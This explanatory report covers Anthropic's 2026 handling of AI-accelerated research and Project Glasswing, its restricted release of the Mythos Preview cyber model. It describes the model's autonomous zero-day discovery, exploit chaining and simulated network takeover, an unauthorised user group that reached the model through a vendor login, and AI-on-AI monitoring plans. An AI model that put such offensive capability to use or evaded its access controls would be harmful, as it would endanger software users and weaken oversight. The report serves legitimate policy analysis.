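Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the second requires the company to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as would earlier have taken two. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration.

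In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version, where it wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from that version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

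The company's position then changed quickly, mostly in documents for investors ahead of its stock market listing.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had in fact missed one in the past, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | It did not think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, but was uncertain |
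| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. There is also a good argument for acting on expectations, because a company that waits for benchmarks to show that research has accelerated will always respond after that research has happened. But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom, so the public would have had to read an amended share prospectus to learn of it.

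### Who can enforce a company's promises

Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic mainly to monitoring itself more closely. Under its policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search those records for security threats and worrying behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans more security research, systematic tests for unwanted goals in its models, and risk reports that outsiders review. These measures are close to what Stix and colleagues recommended. However, monitoring can fail, and the company would rely on AI to supervise AI.

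The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same condition in the October prospectus, where slowing down depends on competitors doing so too. He also reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. The company has therefore told investors that it needs the activity the threshold is meant to govern.

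Other companies have promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. For important steps such as pausing development, most policies used wording like "may consider", and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and Anthropic has since revised its policy. But vague wording is a problem in itself, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to "consider" something.

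Anthropic's board is responsible for enforcement within the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested people that will generally have authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and employees together could overrule the trust. METR can only publish its disagreement, as it did over the August report.

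California law covers companies' published safety policies on internal use, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Investors can sue over losses caused by false statements in a prospectus, but that doesn't protect the public from a dangerous model. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the unredacted study.

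## Project Glasswing: a company chooses who gets access

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic picked the roughly 50 organisations that could use the model and published very little about how it chose them. Over the next six months, it replaced private invitations with an application process, and the US government gained a role in the most sensitive approvals.

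### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

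The developers of all three programs had fixed these flaws by the time Anthropic described them. For many other flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. A hash does not reveal the text, but Anthropic can use it later to prove that it knew of the flaw in April.

Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in its ability to exploit the flaws it found. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more cases. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this skill as one of Anthropic's main reasons for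 restricting the release. They were most concerned by the model's ability to link its exploits into a complete attack.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Even if he is right, Anthropic could have had good reason for caution, because its decision rested largely on Mythos's ability to exploit flaws. But Anthropic ran the Firefox experiment itself, so outside tests carry more weight.

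Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less risky Opus model.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

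Each of these exercises tests one skill, but a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

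The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $12,500 at Mythos Preview's list price. The model was still improving when it reached the cap, so an attacker with more money could probably have done better.

In other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The simulated network lacked active defenders and common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The researchers also told the model to attack and gave it initial access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

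Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of industrial control systems that run physical plants. The institute warned against taking comfort from this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial ones. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested about a month later, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anthropic had kept the same name for a noticeably stronger model, so anyone who relied on the April results was underestimating it.

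### The first partners and their terms

The launch announcement names Anthropic and eleven other organisations: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Tech Brew listed the Pentagon as a participant in May 2026, when the Defense Department was trying to stop using Anthropic's products.

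Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, test programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and run simulated attacks. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, about $2 million each if 50 organisations shared them equally, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay the list price. They could reach the model through Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the partners also distributed the model. The announcement did not set out security conditions for partners or describe how Anthropic would monitor them.

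By 7 April many partners had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's staff therefore had sole use of Mythos for less than the six weeks between its first internal use and the announcement. The partners' early access also led to a dispute about Anthropic's safety policy, which requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. Anthropic treated 7 April as the release date. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required by their RSP*, uses evidence about the launch partners to argue that the company missed its deadline. If a promise takes effect on "release", a company can give a model to some of the world's largest firms before there is agreement that the promise applies.

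Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reported that Anthropic's agreements with partners also included confidentiality terms, which at first limited what they could tell others. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this protection because they were about to share sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic began telling partners they could generally disclose their participation and share findings with other companies, regulators, software maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for reporting flaws responsibly.

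Congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to the restrictions. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) presents the change as a response to him. By Babu's dates, though, Anthropic had started loosening the terms the week before the letter became public. The original terms were at odds with Anthropic's promise to share the programme's lessons, which was part of its justification for the programme. They mattered most for a partner like JPMorganChase, because American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* includes regulators among those with whom banks could now share findings.

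Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws it could disclose. On 22 May, day 45, it published *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, which says that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The update mostly gives totals and selected examples. Anthropic said it could not give more detail until users had installed the fixes.

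Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate report at the 90-day mark in early July. The May update arguably fulfils the promise, because it met the deadline and covers the promised subjects, but it gave outsiders little they could check. Schneier complained that Anthropic was in effect asking readers to trust it. Anthropic later opened a public ledger of individual flaws, which let the security company VulnCheck examine the severity ratings Claude had given them.

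### Uninvited users

People whom Anthropic had not chosen started using Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, based on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

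Bloomberg's source had permission to use some of Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them for another company. To reach the new model, the group apparently needed only those permissions and a good guess about where the model was online. It based the guess on the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, details of which had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps developers train AI.

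The group used the model regularly for two weeks. The source told Bloomberg that the group built things like simple websites and avoided security questions so that Anthropic would not notice. The group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The source has an obvious interest in making the group look harmless, and nobody has published usage records that would confirm this account.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. This was some reassurance about Anthropic's network. But the company had restricted the model because of what a user could do with it, and the group could use it without breaking into that network.

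It is unclear whether Anthropic had to report the unauthorised access to anyone. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but unauthorised access counts only if it involves the model's weights and leads to death or injury. The Discord group had used the running model and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. Anthropic's contracts may have required it to inform its partners, but they are not public. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, seems to have relied on the press for news of the access. Its bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), describes Glasswing as limiting the model to secure environments with strong access controls, then cites a Reuters report that outsiders had got in through a vendor.

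The known damage was small, but the incident weakens the case for restricted access. Commey assumed that attackers would need a little over a year on average to find a substitute, but this group got the model itself in less than a day. One incident is weak evidence about the average, and Anthropic could cut the group off. Still, the restriction depended on every contractor with a login, and those contractors did not appear on any partner list. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had used Mythos before CISA, the US agency that protects civilian government networks.

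### How the group grew

Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the shortage in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint," and added that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more participants.

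On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic said it had worked for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government. It is not clear why the administration changed its mind. The White House had no formal vote on the list at this point, but its objection appears to have delayed the expansion by about a month, during which the organisations on the waiting list had no access.

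The new participants came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic did not name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic also described for the first time how it judged partners' importance. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure, a software vendor with thousands of corporate customers ranks far above a regional hospital, even if the hospital is easier to attack.

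In August Anthropic put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into its scanning product for business customers and began helping other security companies build similar products. The aim was to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the danger is greatest when users can write instructions to the model directly and steer it towards an attack. A scanning product can run Mythos in the background and return only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. In Anthropic's product, a person has to approve every fix before anyone can apply it.

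This partly helps the small defenders Glasswing left out, since a hospital can buy a scan without qualifying for access to the model. It also makes the hospital depend on whichever security companies Anthropic allows to build such products.

### From invitations to applications

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. An earlier version of the program had let security professionals use less powerful Claude models with fewer restrictions. The expanded program also covers Mythos and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

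| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
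| Staff background checks | Not required | Required | Required |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. In April, the same researcher could apply only if they maintained open-source software, and otherwise could not find out how Anthropic was choosing its partners. Applicants for Red Team Access must show that they do red teaming professionally, for example with staff certifications or a redacted test report. Applicants for Specialized Access must also explain what they cannot do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, mass destruction of data and interference in elections.

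Glasswing's members did not go through this. According to Anthropic, they move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models and keep their old terms for the models they already use. Yet Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify for this tier, and that most infrastructure organisations working on defence do not need it. A power company that joined in June can therefore hold access that Anthropic would probably refuse to an identical company applying today. There is a practical case for not interrupting security work in progress, but the exemption leaves the most permissive tier full of organisations that Anthropic chose before publishing any rules for that tier.

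Anthropic keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, according to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers have an exemption under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. They can keep the exemption until a replacement is ready that will store the data on their own systems and run automated checks there. Until then, Anthropic has less evidence to examine if it suspects an exempt customer of misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

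### Who should choose?

Anthropic published more about its selection at each stage, but the detailed rules came last.

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What Anthropic published about selection |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and more than 40 unnamed organisations | They build or maintain critical software |
| 2 June | About 150 unnamed organisations | An attack on their code could be catastrophic; they must meet security requirements, which it did not list |
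| 6 October | Approved applicants, plus existing members | Evidence and security controls for each tier, and general reasons for refusal |

Anthropic's reasons for refusing access give it broad discretion. It considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are sensible, but applicants cannot tell from the published text which countries or customers would disqualify them.

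*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April article in Just Security, makes the broadest criticism of the original decision. It argues that Anthropic chose on its own to withhold the model, that no regulator could have stopped the company from releasing it, and that the next company might make a worse choice. Two months later, the US government showed that it could intervene when it used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models. But it had not designed those controls for judging whether a model was safe to release.

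Just Security proposes letting regulators test a model before a wide release and pause the release if the risk is unacceptable. This would address the danger of a reckless company but do little about the choice of partners, because the regulator would step in only when the developer wants to make the model broadly available. Anthropic could still have given Mythos Preview to the same 50 organisations without anyone's approval.

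Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and notes that selective access lets developers make money from a dangerous model while keeping it from the public. Share prices suggest what was at stake for security companies. Shares in seven of them fell by 5% to 11% in March after an accidentally published draft revealed that Mythos existed, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model* (2026). Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners in April. The other five, including Zscaler and Okta, were not named. Some may have been among the unnamed organisations, but customers and investors had no way to know.

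Anthropic argues that the alternatives were worse because it lacked safeguards good enough for a general release, expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and could protect the most people by fixing the most widely used software first. This is a good argument for moving quickly in April and starting with companies like Microsoft and Apple, but not for keeping the criteria private. Partners had a reason to hide their names, since attackers might target them, but publishing the criteria would not have identified them. Anthropic gave a rough standard in June without any obvious harm, and could have done so in April.

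Anthropic also wrote in April that, in the medium term, an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. The proposal does not specify whether the body would choose who gets a model, inspect how they use it or have any power to stop them. Without those powers, the body could still usefully coordinate repairs, but Anthropic would continue to decide who gets access.

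By October Anthropic had built its own application system and brought the US government into the reviews for the top tier. That gives one public authority a say in the riskiest cases. But many of the organisations involved are outside the United States. A European grid operator that applies for Specialized Access has to satisfy an American company working with the American government, and the operator's own government has no formal role.

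## What early access did to software flaws and attacks

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by saying it would give defenders a head start, and by November 2026 there was enough data for a first test. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, compared firms that had Claude Mythos Preview with firms that could not get it. He found that the firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws in their own software as he would have expected without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. He found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, but attackers still exploited about as many flaws overall as before.

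### The records and the comparison

When a software maker or researcher discloses a flaw, it normally gets a record in an international list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The record gives the date, the affected product and often who found the flaw. Two catalogues, one from the US agency CISA and one from the security company VulnCheck, list the flaws that attackers have used. Mosk combined these sources for 176,384 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 that appear only in China's national database.

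The firms with access are Glasswing's twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at any stage. They had Chinese models, but these were weaker. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write working exploits, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The study therefore measures what Mythos added to the AI tools that firms could already get.

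Mosk also used 26 large firms outside China as a comparison, including Adobe, Intel and five banks. He ended that comparison in May 2026 because some of the firms may have joined Glasswing in June.

Disclosures were rising in general, so a simple before-and-after count would overstate the effect of early access. The average partner disclosed 29 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and about 116 a month in the six months after it, four times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose from 157 to 193 a month, or 23%. Dividing the fourfold increase by 1.23 leaves a factor of about 3.2 that the general trend does not explain.

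Google and Microsoft account for most of that. To give each firm's growth equal weight, Mosk's main estimate uses logarithms:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a given month. The firm effect removes lasting differences, such as Microsoft having far more software than Tenda. The month effect removes changes that affected all firms at once. β is the remaining difference for the firms with access, which Mosk estimates at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures were roughly 120% higher than they would have been without access.

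This comparison only works if, without the model, the partners' disclosures would have grown at the same rate as the Chinese firms'. The evidence for that is fairly good. The two groups did not clearly diverge before March 2026, when the partners started using the model. Setting the launch date a year earlier in the analysis produces no effect, and leaving out any single partner does not change the result much. Mosk also checked whether China had started suppressing disclosures, which would have made the partners look better by comparison, and found no sign of it.

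### More flaws, fixed as fast

| Outcome for firms with access | Before | Estimated change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per firm each month | 29 | About 36 more (+120%) | Chinese firms |
| High-impact flaws per firm each month | 14 | About 23 more (+150%) | Chinese firms |
| Time to fix a flaw that outsiders reported | About 110 days | No slowdown | Other non-Chinese vendors |
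| Share exploited within a month | 1.4% | Down 0.9 percentage points | Chinese firms |
| Number exploited within three months | About 6.5 a month, all partners together | No clear change | Large non-Chinese firms |

The number of high-impact flaws the partners found, meaning those that could do more damage than the median flaw, increased the most. The partners also found more flaws that can be recognized only by understanding what the software is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check. These increased about as much as memory errors that make a program crash, which are the errors AI finds most easily.

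Most of these flaws also appear to be new discoveries. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas publishing a backlog of old reports would have raised it. The number of published flaws found by the average partner's own staff rose from about 4 per month before access to 32 per month afterwards.

To measure fix times, Mosk used data from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws found by outside researchers to vendors and records when the fixes come out. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass other developers' fixes on to users, also kept up, with a median delay of one day.

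These results are about software vendors. Neither JPMorganChase, the only bank among the launch partners, nor the five banks in the comparison group had any published flaws in the period. CVE records are published to warn a product's users, and a bank's internal software has no users outside the bank. The study therefore cannot show whether Mythos made a bank safer. Anthropic offers only an anecdote on that point, in which the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

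### A lower share of flaws exploited

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, equivalent to a drop from about 14 exploited flaws per 1,000 published to about 5.

But the partners were now publishing more flaws. If disclosures rise by 120%, 1,000 flaws become 2,200, and 0.5% of 2,200 is 11. The share of flaws exploited can therefore fall by almost two thirds while the number exploited falls only from 14 to 11. With 2,800 disclosures, the number would still be 14.

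Mosk counted the exploited flaws directly and found no clear change. The count is precise enough to rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall. He calls even the lower share "suggestive rather than established", partly because only 13 firms had access. The comparison with Chinese firms also rests on few cases here, since in the main period attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 of the partners'.

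The share of published flaws that were zero-days, meaning that attackers were already using them when they became public, fell by about 70%. Defenders may be finding more flaws before attackers use them, but the share could also fall without that. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody has noticed an attack. The flaws they find by scanning their code have usually not been used in one, so adding many of them lowers the share of zero-days even if attackers change nothing. The number of zero-days did not fall, though it may later, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days of mid-2026 before the launch.

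Broader counts also show that attacks have not risen with disclosures. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws rose 45% in six months. In *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) likewise found no noticeable change in the time between a flaw's publication and the first listed attack. They give two possible explanations: defenders may have kept up with the additional flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale. The records cannot distinguish between these, and the second would be much less reassuring because it could change quickly.

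### Outside researchers moved to other code

Large vendors pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had at least one credited discovery in 2024 and did not work for a partner. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China, and were just as likely to remain active. Outsiders apparently moved to code where they had less competition once vendors' own staff started finding flaws with Mythos. This shift would spread some of the benefit to firms without access.

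The shift is small in absolute terms. Even among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on partners' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw found there every two years. Some of the shift may also predate Glasswing, because researchers who stand out in one year tend to find fewer flaws in later years.

Outside reports to the partners tripled overall, mostly because of people with no credits from 2024. Lbath and colleagues see the same pattern across all software, where first-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026. Established researchers may therefore have been competing with newcomers using public AI tools as well as with the vendors' own teams. Mosk does not yet have data on how established researchers' earnings changed.

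### How much of this was Mythos?

Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and their large security teams could act on what the model found. Mosk's method accounts for lasting differences between partners and other firms, but not for any other changes that affected large American firms at the same time.

One such change was Anthropic's public release in February 2026 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Chinese firms also could not use. When Mosk allows for a separate effect from February, the increase he attributes to Mythos falls from about 120% to about 63%. Some of the doubling may therefore have come from a model that most firms outside China could buy. The effect was also larger from June onwards, when partners could start using newer Anthropic models too.

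The estimated increase is only about 40% when measured against the 26 large non-Chinese firms, and this estimate is less certain. It covers just the first two months and is probably too low, because the comparison group included at least one company with access to Mythos. That company is Cloudflare, a web infrastructure firm that Anthropic cited in May as an example of a partner and that had found 2,000 bugs.

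Oracle is harder to classify because it was not a launch partner, yet its disclosures rose from 28 per month before April to 719 per month from June to September. It may have joined Glasswing later, or it may have used other tools. Anthropic kept most of its partner list private, so researchers cannot reliably sort firms into those with and without access, which makes the programme harder to evaluate.

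Mythos very probably raised disclosures, and 40% to 120% is a reasonable range for the increase. But disclosures don't directly measure security, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in the partners' software. A firm that publishes 100 flaws may have removed most of them or hardly any of the total. Lbath and colleagues found no sign that the supply of flaws is running out. Among flaws of known age, reports of severe ones at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in late 2026 as in 2025.

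### Epoch AI's count and the 10,000 flaws

Epoch AI counted only high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 large software organisations. It found more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in the highest month before the Mythos announcement. The count confirms a sharp rise, but it has no comparison group, and the 21 organisations include some that were not launch partners, such as Adobe and Intel. Epoch AI also warns that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

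In May, Anthropic reported that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month, across 13 firms. Most of the difference is probably because vendors normally don't publish a flaw until they have a fix.

The model's severity ratings may have inflated the partners' total of serious flaws. When outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical, 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a wider gap among flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. If the partners' total relied on the model's ratings and 62% of those held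 up, the number of serious flaws would be nearer 6,000.

Anthropic did not explain who rated the partners' flaws. Outsiders cannot work it out either, because Anthropic's public dashboard covers only open-source software, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix do not appear there.

### Why patching can be a bottleneck when fixes are no slower

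In the same May update, Anthropic wrote that progress on security was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by finding them. Mosk's finding on fix times is about different flaws, so it doesn't contradict this. Mosk's measures cover only flaws that were fixed and disclosed, which leaves out any still waiting in a queue. They also mainly describe companies that pay people to fix their products.

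Many open-source maintainers are volunteers working in their spare time. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. The queue had grown by 2 November, when the dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed that its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched only 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found a different total in the accompanying list of individual flaws, where only 217 were marked as fixed.

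How a report reaches the maintainer seems to matter a great deal, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected:

| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google's AI bug finder) | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| syzbot (automated tool, older than AI bug finders) | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |

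This comparison is imperfect because the flaws differ in severity and some of the reports are recent. But syzbot's record shows that maintainers left most bulk reports unfixed even before AI started producing them.

In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed bug reports to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers hear about flaws sooner but must check the reports themselves. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* suggests judging such programmes by accepted fixes per hour of maintainer time, a measure that time spent on those 19 reports would lower.

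Companies that scan their own code can patch flaws more easily. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a public model less capable than Mythos. For many organisations, having staff who can write and release fixes may matter more than access to the best model.

### Organisations without access

The Chinese firms fell behind the partners, but there is no sign that their own position got worse. They published more flaws than before, and more independent researchers received credit for finding them. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control because it gives firms in some countries better means of securing their software than it gives firms in others.

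This advantage may not last long. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out four months after the partners got Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, it produced complete working exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Excluded firms can use it to check their own code, but attackers can use it too. Commey assumed that attackers typically need about a year to find a substitute. If they typically need four months, a six-month head start works about 55% of the time instead of 74%.

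Most hospitals and local utilities depend on vendors for fixes, and they now have many more to install. Microsoft's flaw disclosures rose from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 a month between June and September. Delay is also riskier now that AI can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack. Mosk's data only cover the period up to the vendor's fix, so they cannot show whether a hospital that uses the software is any safer.

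## Banks, utilities and hospitals: the duties of an early user

US financial authorities responded to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it but wrote no rules for banks that would use it. Those banks, and the utilities and healthcare organisations that joined Project Glasswing later, still have duties under older rules about suppliers, incidents and recovery. These rules fit an unreleased model badly because they depend on an institution being able to examine what it buys and replace it if the supplier withdraws it.

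### The warning to Wall Street

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted the banks to take precautions against attacks using Mythos or similar models. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, while Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend.

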